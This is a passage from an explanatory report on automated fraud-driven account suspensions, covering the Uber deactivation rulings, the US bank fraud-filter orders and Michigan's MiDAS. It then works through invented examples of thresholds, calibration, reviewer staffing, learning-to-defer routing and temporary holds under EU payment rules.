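- **Contact with the drivers.** The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before a final decision.
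- **Specific accusations.** The messages to the three drivers said that they had committed fraud but did not say what they had done.

It also counted against Uber that its privacy statement described the deactivation of users it had identified as fraudulent as an automated decision. A company that tells users this will struggle to convince a court that its employees make the decisions.

The court concluded that the human involvement had not been shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Biber notes that the court also considered the risk team's location in Kraków, Poland. Distance alone is not a good reason to doubt a review, since an analyst in Kraków can read a file as well as one in London. Failing to contact the driver matters more, because the analyst then has only the data Uber already holds.

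The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible. The message to this driver had also described the conduct behind the decision. Although all four cases were labelled "human review" and involved the same software and risk team, Uber satisfied the court in only one.

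However, an interview does not guarantee a fair decision, because the interviewer may have already made up their mind. The court only had to decide whether a human had taken part, not whether the fourth driver was guilty of fraud.

Accounts of the judgment differ on its result. WageIndicator reports that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, but it also summarizes the court as finding that Uber had not shown the review to be more than symbolic. It lists the case as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796, which is a related judgment from the same day. Biber, who cites the deactivation judgment by paragraph, gives its number as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793. Her account of the outcome matches those of BDK Advokati and the barrister Turner (2023), who writes that the court overturned the 2021 finding on human review.

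The judgment is strong evidence that a firm cannot rely on a written procedure alone, but much weaker evidence about how Uber's reviewers behaved. The court's finding is consistent with reviewers who studied each file carefully but kept poor records, and with reviewers who confirmed every signal within seconds. Three drivers are also too few to show how the team treated everyone else. The rate at which the two employees cleared drivers flagged by the software would have been more informative, though even a high rate would not prove that they had cleared the right people.

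### Why the label matters for the explanation

The drivers wanted their accounts back, and they also wanted to know why Uber had accused them. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the appeal rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. Uber therefore owed the drivers this explanation only if its reviewers' work was symbolic rather than real. In that case, Uber had to tell them which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight each carried.

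Uber argued that such details were trade secrets and would help people evade its fraud checks. The court accepted that a company may have secrets to protect, but held that refusing to disclose anything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because Uber could give partial information.

Metikoš objects to the court's narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes, and the person affected still has an interest in understanding the decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. His objection seems right for fraud cases. Under the Dutch reading, a firm that adds a reviewer may owe the account holder less information, although the account holder needs information to show that the review was inadequate.

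Uber still did not provide the explanation after the appeal. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that it had failed to comply in the cases of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, puts the penalties at €4,000 a day. According to the union, the only new information Uber had supplied concerned the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already found to be symbolic. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated.

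Personnel Today reported that Uber took a similar position in public, saying that the accounts had been flagged because of "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions. The judge said Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business worked, and she refused to cap the penalties. The drivers had won their appeal six months earlier and still did not know why the software had flagged them.

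### The 2026 fine

Uber's largest penalty came from the Dutch data protection authority, which fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. The only larger GDPR fine has been €1.2 billion against Meta, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection regulator, says that the case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. It had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

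The 2026 decision covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Uber's systems tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. When the software flagged possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the account. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. CNIL reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers about the decisions.

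The regulator's finding concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, which software made alone, whereas the Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling was about permanent removals for fraud, where Uber said that two people had reviewed each case. A driver could have gone through both, first losing access automatically and then losing the account after a review that might have been only symbolic. Such a driver would have stopped earning before a reviewer opened the case.

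Uber has said it will appeal the decision, so a court may still reduce or annul the fine. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were brief, that people reviewed permanent ones, and that few drivers were affected.

The first point could help Uber on appeal, even though it does not contradict the finding that no human was involved. Article 22 covers only decisions with a significant effect, and a very short suspension may not have one.

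Uber's second point fits the fraud part of the decision, which concerned only temporary deactivation. It fits the ratings part less well, because the regulator found that software also permanently removed drivers for low ratings. Uber and the regulator may disagree about the facts or about what counts as review.

Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* reports Uber's figure of 126 people in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That is a small number for such a large platform, but it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it excludes drivers whom the software temporarily blocked for suspected fraud. That group could be much larger, because blocking a driver with software costs the company almost nothing.

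The GDPR links the maximum fine to a company's worldwide turnover, so a large company can pay more than a small one for the same conduct. The size of the fine is therefore a poor guide to the number of people harmed. We also can't tell from the decision how many of the blocked drivers had committed fraud. Article 22 protects drivers whether or not they committed fraud, so a regulator can find a breach without determining which ones did.

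### Two American banks and their fraud filters

American regulators have handled similar failures under consumer protection law, where they asked whether a bank had treated its customers unfairly. That test does not depend on whether the decision counts as "solely automated".

In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, issued an order against Bank of America. The bank ran prepaid debit cards on which several states paid unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Criminals stole money from many of these cards. Federal rules on electronic payments require a bank to investigate when a cardholder reports a transaction that they did not make.

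The CFPB found that in late 2020 the bank replaced reasonable investigations with an automated filter based on a simple set of flags. When the filter marked a cardholder's claim as suspicious, the bank rejected the claim and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to their remaining benefits because the bank suspected them of fraud. The bank also made it hard for people to unfreeze their accounts. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $125 million. The bank also had to compensate cardholders, which the regulators expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

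Wells Fargo used an automated filter to look for fraudulent deposits. According to the CFPB's December 2022 order against the bank, the filter was faulty and led Wells Fargo to freeze more than one million accounts, even when it could have acted without harming customers. On average, customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks. One alternative would have been to hold only the suspicious deposit and leave the rest of the balance available.

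The Wells Fargo order also covered car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees, so the account freezes cost the bank far less than the order's $3.7 billion total. The bank had to pay a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion to customers. Deposit account customers were to receive more than $500 million, including $205 million for surprise overdraft fees.

Bank of America cardholders already had a legal right to an investigation, but the bank stopped investigating properly when fraud claims surged. A fraud wave increases the number of cases that need a reviewer and also gives the bank a strong reason to save on reviewers. That right did little to help cardholders until regulators intervened, and by then many had gone without benefits they needed for food and rent.

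Neither order reliably shows whether people would have made better decisions than the filters. Some of the frozen accounts must have involved real fraud, so the million freezes cannot all have been false positives. Both banks also settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the evidence. In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB released some companies from their consent orders early. The two orders are therefore better evidence of what the bureau found in 2022 than of what binds either bank today.

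### Michigan: error rates with and without a human

The best-known comparison between automated fraud findings and those handled by a human comes from unemployment benefits. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and treated discrepancies as possible fraud.

Some discrepancies arose because employers reported wages by quarter and MiDAS could spread those wages evenly across the weeks. Suppose a cook earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Spread over the quarter, her wages would come to about $460 a week, and the system could then flag her for hiding income in weeks when she had earned nothing.

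MiDAS sent people a questionnaire about the discrepancy, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take money from their wages and tax refunds. Many people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money.

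The state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its past cases. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
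| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93% error rate also often quoted for MiDAS comes from an earlier stage of the review that covered 22,427 automated findings. The two figures are compatible because they describe different sets of cases. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

The error rate in the table was roughly half as high when a person took part, but this may reflect existing differences between the cases rather than the effect of human review. The agency did not assign cases to people or software at random. The software could decide alone when someone failed to answer the questionnaire, whereas someone who replied and disputed the accusation was probably more likely to reach an employee.

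A difference of this kind could explain the whole gap, even if employees confirmed every flag they saw. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are only two kinds of flag. Weak flags, such as those based on averaged wages, are wrong 90% of the time, and strong flags, such as those backed by payslips, are wrong 30% of the time. If 92% of the cases decided by software rested on weak flags, about 85% of its findings would be wrong. If only 23% of the cases handled by employees rested on weak flags, about 44% of their findings would be wrong.

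On the other hand, employees may have helped more than the table suggests if they received the more difficult cases. The available figures also count only findings of fraud, so they leave out people whom an employee cleared before the agency made a finding. Clearing those people may have been the most useful part of human review. To measure the effect of human review, the agency would have had to send similar flags to both routes and follow every case, including the ones it dropped.

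Even without that comparison, the 44% figure means that employees took part in nearly 10,000 wrong accusations of fraud. "Some human involvement" could mean a full investigation or a brief look at a screen. The employees also relied at least partly on the same records that had caused the software's errors. An employee who saw only the averaged wages could not have known that the cook was out of work.

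## Thresholds, routing and reviewer capacity

Michigan's agency learned how often its software was wrong only after accusing tens of thousands of people. A firm can estimate much of this in advance if it knows how common fraud is among its accounts and how often its model makes mistakes. It can use the same arithmetic to work out how many reviewers it needs. All the figures below for Ana's payment service are invented.

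### Why most flagged accounts are honest

In a typical month, 0.2% of the service's 1,000,000 accounts are fraudulent, which is 2,000 accounts. The model flags 80% of them, or 1,600, and misses 400. It also flags 0.5% of honest accounts. This low error rate still produces 4,990 false flags because the service has 998,000 honest accounts. Only about 24% of the 6,590 flags are on fraudulent accounts. This percentage is the system's precision.

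An honest customer has a 99.5% chance of getting through the month without a flag, yet a flagged customer is still about three times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. A reviewer who has heard only the 99.5% figure will expect nearly every flag to be right, because it is easy to confuse the model's performance on honest customers with its precision, the share of flagged customers who are fraudulent.

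Precision changes with the base rate, meaning the share of all accounts that are fraudulent, and with the threshold that staff choose:

| Situation | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 0.2% fraud | 1,600 | 4,990 | 24% |
| Fraud falls to 0.1% | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Fraud rises to 1% | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| Stricter threshold: catches 60% of fraud, flags 0.1% of honest accounts | 1,200 | 998 | 55% |
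| Looser threshold: catches 90% of fraud, flags 2% of honest accounts | 1,800 | 19,960 | 8% |

Precision depends on the base rate of fraud, so a firm should be careful with precision figures from someone else's data. In the test data Deng uses, about 0.15% of card transactions were fraudulent, against 6.3% of labelled bitcoin transactions. If the invented model kept the same error rates, its precision would be about 19% at the card rate and over 90% at the bitcoin rate.

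The case against accounts near the threshold is also weaker than the average suggests. Moving from the stricter threshold to the service's usual one adds 4,392 flags, of which only 400 (9%) are correct. The looser threshold adds another 15,170, of which 200 are correct. These added accounts are what matter when staff choose a threshold.

### The loss from acting and the loss from waiting

To choose a threshold, the service has to compare two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an account is fraudulent, L_fraud the loss if the service leaves a fraudulent account open, and L_wrong the loss if it suspends an honest one. Leaving the account open has an expected loss of *p* × L_fraud. Suspending it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_wrong. Suspension is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which works out as:

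*p* > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_fraud)

The probability of fraud at which a service should suspend an account depends on how much a wrong suspension costs relative to a missed fraud. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for checking predicted probabilities, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) both give this standard result. If a missed fraud costs €1,000 and a wrong suspension costs €250, the service should suspend an account once the probability of fraud passes 0.2. If a wrong suspension costs €2,000 instead, the probability has to pass 0.67.

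A wrong suspension may cost €250 or €2,000, depending on whose losses the service counts. The service might lose €250 in fees and support costs, while Ana loses €1,750 because she misses a rent payment and cannot buy materials for her next job. If an account has a 40% chance of being fraudulent, a service that counts only its own losses expects to lose €150 by suspending it and €400 by leaving it open, so it suspends the account. Including the customer's losses raises the expected loss from suspending to €1,200, so the service should leave the account open. A service that ignores its customers' losses will therefore set its threshold too low, even if its model is excellent.

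Cost formulas in fraud research often leave out what an innocent customer loses. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) sets the threshold for each transfer by dividing a fixed cost by the amount transferred, with no separate term for that loss. Under this rule, a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud counts as fraudulent, which is sensible if the bank then phones the customer. The BBVA card figures, €1.10 for a false positive and about €26 for a missed fraud, would give a threshold of only 4%. That may be reasonable for declining a card payment, but it is far too low for suspending an account.

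In *FiFAR*, a simulated dataset of fraud reviews, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a wrongly rejected applicant may be left without a bank account or credit. But they derive their cost ratio from a target of wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants, not from an estimate of what those applicants lose. Under this ratio, one missed fraud is as bad as about 19 wrong rejections. If a missed fraud costs €1,000, a wrong rejection costs about €54, which seems far too little for someone who cannot open an account.

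The losses also differ between customers. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that a system can use a separate threshold for each record. The service could require much stronger evidence to suspend an account that receives someone's income than to suspend one unused for a year. It won't know every customer's circumstances, but it can see regular wages or rent payments in the account.

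### What a score of 0.93 means

The rule only works with a probability, and a fraud score may not be one. When scores are calibrated, they match the actual rate of fraud, so about 67% of accounts with a score of 0.67, for example, turn out to be fraudulent. Ana's service flags accounts with scores above 0.90. If those scores were calibrated, at least 90% of the flags would be right, but only 24% are, so it isn't safe to read her score of 0.93 as a 93% chance of fraud.

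One possible reason is that the model was trained on a sample with a much larger share of fraudulent accounts than the service sees in practice, as teams often do because fraud is so rare. Suppose the sample had equal numbers of fraudulent and honest accounts. *Classifier Calibration* gives a correction for the change in base rate. With it, an account would need a score of 0.998 before it was more likely to be fraudulent than honest. Ana's 0.93 would become a probability of about 2.6%, far below even the 0.2 threshold, so the service should not suspend her on the score alone.

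A firm can repair scores like these if it has reliable outcomes for past cases. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), which covers financial fraud detection, describes Platt scaling, which converts raw scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to past results. Staff can check the result with a reliability diagram, which plots the predicted probability for each group of accounts against the share that were actually fraudulent. However, if reviewers have wrongly confirmed many suspensions, the records will count honest people as fraudsters, and the corrected scores will be too high as well.

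Calibration also becomes less accurate as customers and criminals change their behaviour. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) recommends monitoring score stability and expected loss over a rolling period, and adjusting thresholds when either changes.

Even perfectly calibrated scores produce false positives. Among 1,000 accounts that each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 100 belong to honest people, and the score alone can't identify which ones.

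### How many reviewers the service needs

If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 6,590 flags a month require 1,647.5 hours of work. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases, 22 days a month, provides 132 hours. The service therefore needs about 12.5 reviewers.

Suppose there are ten reviewers. They can close 240 cases a day, but about 300 arrive, so the backlog grows by about 60 a day. By the end of the month it reaches 1,310 cases, more than five days' work for the whole team. After three months, a new case waits over 16 working days. If the service has already blocked the account, the holder can't use it during that time.

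Managers can avoid the backlog by cutting the time per case to 12 minutes. The log would then record that a person reviewed every flag on time. But a reviewer may need the three minutes that were cut to phone Ana and ask about the €4,000, and that call could be the only way to clear her. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in a six-hour day has 1.8 minutes for each.

The service could also raise its threshold. The stricter threshold in the table would produce only 2,198 flags and require about four reviewers, but it would miss another 400 frauds. At €1,000 each, those frauds would cost €400,000 a month, while reviewing the 4,392 flags that the stricter threshold removes would take about 1,100 hours. Hiring reviewers for those hours would be worthwhile at up to about €360 an hour if they found all 400 frauds, or about €180 if they found only half. Understaffing would therefore probably lose more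 money than it saves, although this depends on the assumed losses and on what reviewers do with the cases.

Hiring exactly 12.5 reviewers would not be enough either, because cases don't arrive evenly. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a review team as a queue with limited capacity, in which each new case delays the cases behind it. A review therefore costs more than the reviewer's wage, and the cost rises as the queue grows. In this model, the cheapest policy sends fewer cases to humans when the backlog is long and more when the AI has become less reliable. These responses can conflict when fraud changes suddenly, because reviewers face more cases while the AI makes more mistakes. Beyond a certain point, no policy can keep errors within limits without the queue growing forever.

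This result is theoretical, and the model assumes that all reviewers are equally good, but the temptation it describes is real. Bank of America, for example, stopped investigating properly when claims surged. If a firm follows the cheapest policy for suspensions, whether Ana gets a human decision could depend on how busy the review team is that day. A better response to a backlog would be to limit which restrictions software can impose until the team catches up.

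### Reviewing every proposed suspension

The simplest routing rule sends all 6,590 flags to a reviewer. A person looks at every case before an account is suspended, so reviewers see the model's high-confidence mistakes as well as its low-confidence ones. This rule also fits the Platform Work Directive most closely, since the directive requires a human to make the decision. It fails when the team is too small, because reviewers fall behind or rush.

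The order of the queue matters too. *DKFraudNet*, a paper on finding fraudulent users, ranks users by risk and measures how far down the list staff must go to find a given share of the fraud. In the invented example, reviewing the 0.66% of accounts with flags finds 80% of the fraud, provided the reviewers recognise it. This measure is useful to a fraud team, but it counts only the fraud found, so clearing Ana would not improve the result. If the service has already blocked some accounts, it should also consider how badly each customer needs the money, even if that moves an account with a lower score up the queue.

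### Reviewing only the uncertain scores

Many firms save time by using two thresholds, so that people review only the scores in between. Suppose Ana's service automatically suspends every account above the stricter threshold. That leaves 4,392 cases to review, which requires about 8.3 reviewers, so a team of ten can manage. But the service now suspends 2,198 accounts a month without review, and 998 of them belong to honest people. Under EU law, these suspensions are automated decisions and need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

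There is a good economic argument for this approach. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* compares accepting a customer, rejecting them or asking for a further check, where the check costs something and sometimes fails. The same formula can be used for human review. If a review costs €10 and the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the expected loss from review is:

€10 + 0.2 × [*p* × L_fraud + (1 − *p*) × L_wrong]

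With L_fraud at €1,000 and L_wrong at €2,000, review is the cheapest option when the probability of fraud is between about 0.34 and 0.88. Below that range, leaving the account open costs less on average. Above it, suspending the account without review costs less on average because an imperfect reviewer would release too many fraudsters.

If the service treats Ana's score of 0.93 as a probability, it is above the range, and she loses her account without review. Her corrected probability of 2.6% is below the range, so the service should leave her account open. A firm that uses this rule with uncalibrated scores can deny review to the people who most need it.

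Calibration does not fully solve the problem, because a score reflects only the data the model receives. Ana's new phone and quick payment make her look like a money mule, and the model has no data on the decorating job that explains them. An honest customer whose behaviour more closely resembles past fraud gets a higher score, and a reviewer is less likely to see the case. If an employer starts paying 500 people through an account once used by criminals, all 500 could receive very high scores for the same mistaken reason.

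Nobody reviews the high-scoring accounts before software suspends them, so the service may not notice a wrongful suspension unless the account holder appeals. The service can measure these errors before anyone complains only by having people check a random sample of the accounts that software would otherwise handle alone.

### Learning to defer

Under the two-threshold rule, the service sends a case to a reviewer when the model is uncertain, whether or not a reviewer would do better. Under an alternative called learning to defer, the routing system also estimates how likely a human is to be right. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) states the basic principle of deferring to an expert who is more accurate than the model on a particular case. If the model has a 75% chance of being right about Ana, one reviewer 70% and another 85%, her case goes to the second reviewer.

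That reviewer may already have a full queue. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with three components that takes this into account. The first estimates whether a case is fraudulent. The second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly, and can learn from past cases that were each reviewed by only one analyst. The third assigns a batch of cases together to minimise the total expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

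Most of the fraud-specific evidence comes from this group, several of whom work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. Their experiments use applications to open bank accounts, so a wrong decision denies someone a new account rather than cutting them off from money they already hold. The dataset contains one million synthetic applications modelled on real ones, and the analysts are simulated.

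In the *FiFAR* experiments, Alves and colleagues simulated 50 analysts with different skills and biases and tested routing methods in 300 scenarios. The simplest method automatically declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigned the next-highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. Two other methods used predictions of which analyst would do best on each case.

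With a mixed team, all three methods did better than the model alone. The simple one did best, cutting the cost of errors by 16% to 19%, compared with 14% to 17% for the more sophisticated methods. The researchers suspect they had too few examples of fraud to learn each analyst's strengths. Predicting the analysts' errors worked better in some teams where the analysts behaved more simply, for instance by relying on fewer details. Human review helped less when the analysts were strongly influenced by the model's score, because they tended to repeat its mistakes.

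A lower total cost did not make the decisions fairer. With the model alone, one age group was wrongly rejected at about a third of the other's rate, and this gap was slightly wider in mixed teams using the simple method. Models trained on this data tend to raise more false alerts about applicants aged 50 and over. If the system automatically declines the highest-scoring applications, no reviewer can correct those errors.

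The 2024 experiments were more favourable to learning to defer. Alves and colleagues tested teams of nine simulated analysts in six scenarios with different error costs and numbers of alerts. Their method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and was significantly better than the main competing method in five scenarios. In the sixth, the result was inconclusive and the method did no better than random assignment. When the researchers assigned a very low cost to false positives, the estimates of which analysts would be right were unreliable.

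In one typical scenario, the simulated analysts rejected about 34 of every 100 alerts, and 25 of those rejections were wrong. The researchers had designed these analysts to cost less on average than rejecting every alert, which is an easy standard to meet when the definition of cost makes missed fraud so expensive. Routing can therefore reduce the total cost while many honest applicants are still rejected. A firm using the method for suspensions would first need to add its customers' losses to the calculation.

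Learning to defer could also create problems for staff. Alves and colleagues point out that the system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse. They suggest sometimes assigning cases at random, which also shows how each analyst's performance is changing.

Later research addresses other weaknesses of learning-to-defer systems. *When More Experts Hurt* examines why adding experts can make these systems learn less well. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and Ng, 2026) proposes a training method that remains stable with more experts and still uses those with rare skills, but it was tested on images and land-cover data, not fraud. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for people improving as they warm up and then getting tired. This could matter a lot in a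 fraud team, where the 80th case of the day may get less attention than the tenth.

These results do not yet show that learning to defer would protect real account holders, because simulated analysts cannot phone a customer or find an invoice that the model never received. The method also leaves some cases to software, and any suspensions in those cases would be automated decisions, however carefully the system selected the cases. It would be safer to use the method only to assign cases to reviewers, with a person still deciding every suspension.

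### Deciding when software may act alone

All these routing rules depend on error rates that may be out of date. In a preprint from August 2026, Deng proposes that a firm should automate a decision only when it has enough recent evidence that the error rate is acceptable. The method works as follows:

1. The firm selects cases at random for audit, including cases that software would otherwise decide alone, and waits for the true outcomes.
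2. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors and calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate.
3. It adds an allowance for changes since the audits, which is larger when the evidence is older.
4. If the total is within the firm's limit, software may decide those cases. Otherwise, people do.

In Deng's online payments example, a firm accepts up to 2% fraud among automatically approved transactions. It has audited 6,643 low-scoring transactions and found 85 errors, or about 1.3%. The cautious estimate of the error rate is 1.906%, so software may approve transactions in this range. But the audits are 15 days old on average. If the firm allowed for the error rate rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, the estimate would be about 2.06%, and the firm would need a stricter threshold.

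The firm has to make some allowance of this kind. Deng proves that past results and current scores cannot guarantee today's error rate unless the firm assumes something about how fast that rate can change. All the available data could be the same whether the software is right about every new case or wrong about every one.

Deng tested the method on three datasets. The results below assume no change since the audits, which is the most favourable case for automation:

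| Data | Fraudulent or illicit cases in the test period | Decided by software | Average review workload | Workload in the busiest 1% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 3.7% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 38% or more |
| ULB-Worldline, card payments | 0.15% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 100% |
| Elliptic++, bitcoin transactions | 6.3% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 65% or more |

The two middle columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the cases that software decides.

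The high automation rates come almost entirely from approvals. Deng let software block transactions only if at most 5% of those blocked were legitimate. The method found enough evidence that it met this limit only in the bitcoin data, so software never blocked online or card payments. Ana's service is much further from the limit, since 76% of its flags are wrong, or 45% with the stricter threshold. If the service applied Deng's limit to suspensions, a person would have to decide every one.

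Auditing more cases can reduce people's workload up to a point, then increase it. For online payments with a three-day wait for outcomes, auditing 5% of cases left people with 27.0% of the work, and auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%. Auditing 30% raised it to 37.6% because reviewers spent more time checking decisions that software could already make. Longer waits for outcomes can also remove most of the benefit. When the wait in the card data rose from zero to seven hours, the share of periods in which the method could authorise any automation fell from 25.4% to 2.9%.

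The averages would also be a poor basis for deciding how many reviewers to hire. A team able to review 30% of online payments would have enough capacity on average but be overloaded in about 9% of periods. In the card data, the same capacity would be too small more than half the time.

Deng's method is reliable only if its allowance for change is large enough. In one stress test, when the allowance was half of what it should have been, the method authorised unsafe automation up to 61% of the time. A very large allowance avoids this but sends nearly everything back to people. Compared with a fixed threshold based on earlier audits, the method needed slightly less review for online payments (24.1% against 26.3%) but more for the other two datasets. For card payments, the fixed threshold automated 88.6% of cases and still kept fraud well below the limit. The method can therefore add review work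 to protect against changes that may not happen.

The largest weakness is that the audits were simulated. The datasets contain no real random audits or analyst decisions, so Deng selected cases by computer and revealed their dataset labels after a chosen delay. In effect, every audit found the right answer, whereas a real auditor can make mistakes and may never learn the truth about an account that the service suspended. Deng also counts reviews without modelling how long each one takes or how long cases wait in the queue. For someone locked out of an account, that wait can matter more than the size of the review team.

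## Temporary holds, notice and appeal

A firm whose reviewers cannot reach a case in time may want to restrict the account first and review it afterwards. This can be the right approach to a suspicious payment. An innocent customer can usually tolerate the restriction if it is narrow and brief.

### The case for acting first

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation leaves almost no time for review because the money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds. An analyst cannot open a file or phone the customer in that time, and a criminal who receives the money can send it on just as fast. The regulation's first duties began on 9 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation* (2024). Since October 2025, payment firms in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments as well as receive them, as Vixio's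 *Instant By Default* (2025) reports.

Waiting also puts other people's money at risk. At a webinar covered in The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), a compliance consultant cited official figures of €4.2 billion in fraudulent payments across the European Economic Area in 2024, 17% more than the year before. Credit transfers made up €2.5 billion of this, and customers bore about 85% of the losses on them, so the person who loses money because of a slow review is often as innocent as Ana.

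Since 7 October 2024, UK firms have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The government gave firms more time to check payments partly for this reason, according to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The sending and receiving firms normally share the cost, so a firm that lets a mule account operate can have to pay part of the reimbursement.

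These are good reasons to stop a payment within seconds, but not usually to suspend the whole account. If software refuses Ana's €3,500 payment, the money stays in her account, where a victim could still get it back. Suspension would also stop later payments, but software can check each of those as it is made. The main exception is when a criminal keeps trying smaller amounts until one gets through, in which case the service may need to block all outgoing payments.

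The ten-second limit means the service cannot hold an instant payment for an hour while someone reviews it, so the software has to refuse it or let it through. If the software refuses it, Ana could send an ordinary transfer, which leaves time for a phone call.

### Restrictions from mildest to most severe

| Measure | What an innocent customer loses | How far the firm can undo the harm | What it may fail to stop |
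|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for fresh identification | A few minutes, or longer without the right documents | Almost fully | A mule using their own account |
| Delay one payment | Prompt payment of one bill | Mostly, apart from late fees | The next payment |
| Cap outgoing transfers | Large payments, such as rent | Mostly | Many small transfers |
| Block all outgoing payments | Use of the whole balance | Partly, since bills go unpaid | More stolen money coming in |
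| Suspend the account | The balance and new income | Partly, since customers may go elsewhere | Accounts at other firms |
| Terminate the account | The account, and perhaps the chance of another | Poorly | Accounts at other firms |

The order is only a rough guide, because delaying one rent payment can hurt more than a cap that still allows the rent payment. The mildest measure is not always the right one. Asking Ana to identify herself again would probably stop a thief who had taken over her account, but it wouldn't help if the service suspected her of being a mule, because she would pass the check. Holding the €3,500 and asking for the supplier's invoice would address that suspicion.

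Some delays don't depend on a fraud score. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, as published by the European Parliament (2026) in May, sets a four-hour delay when a customer remotely activates a payment app or raises a spending limit. Activating the app on Ana's new phone would trigger this delay, unless she had changed it or opted out beforehand. Because the delay applies to everyone, it doesn't imply that a customer is suspected of fraud, and it gives the real owner of a hijacked account a chance to notice the message and react.

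The same text may make caps harder to use. It forbids firms from unilaterally changing the spending limits agreed in the customer's contract, but lets them block a card or other payment instrument when they have objective reasons to suspect fraud. A cautious firm could conclude that a full block is legally safer than a cap, which would be bad for innocent customers. Firms could avoid this by agreeing in the contract how a temporary cap would work, though nobody has yet tested such a clause.

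According to Finologee, a financial technology company, the agreed text also allows the recipient's firm to return an incoming payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and requires it to do so if the evidence is "clear and incontrovertible". Ana's service could use this narrower option to send back the €4,000 and leave the rest of her money alone. She would still have to persuade her customer to pay again, perhaps after she had finished the work.

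### Whether a short hold is a significant decision

The length of a hold is a poor guide to its effect. A shopper whose card payment the bank holds can usually pay with another card within a minute. A bank can release frozen wages later, but that does not help someone whose rent was due during the hold. If a platform blocks a driver on Saturday and restores the account on Sunday, it can pay compensation, but it cannot give back Saturday's jobs because other drivers have already done them.

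Article 22 of the GDPR does not say how long a hold must last before its effect is significant. Reasonable factors to consider include what the person cannot do during the hold, whether they have another way to pay or earn, how long such holds last in practice, and how often they recur. A single one-hour hold may be trivial, but one every Friday evening could take a large part of a courier's weekly income.

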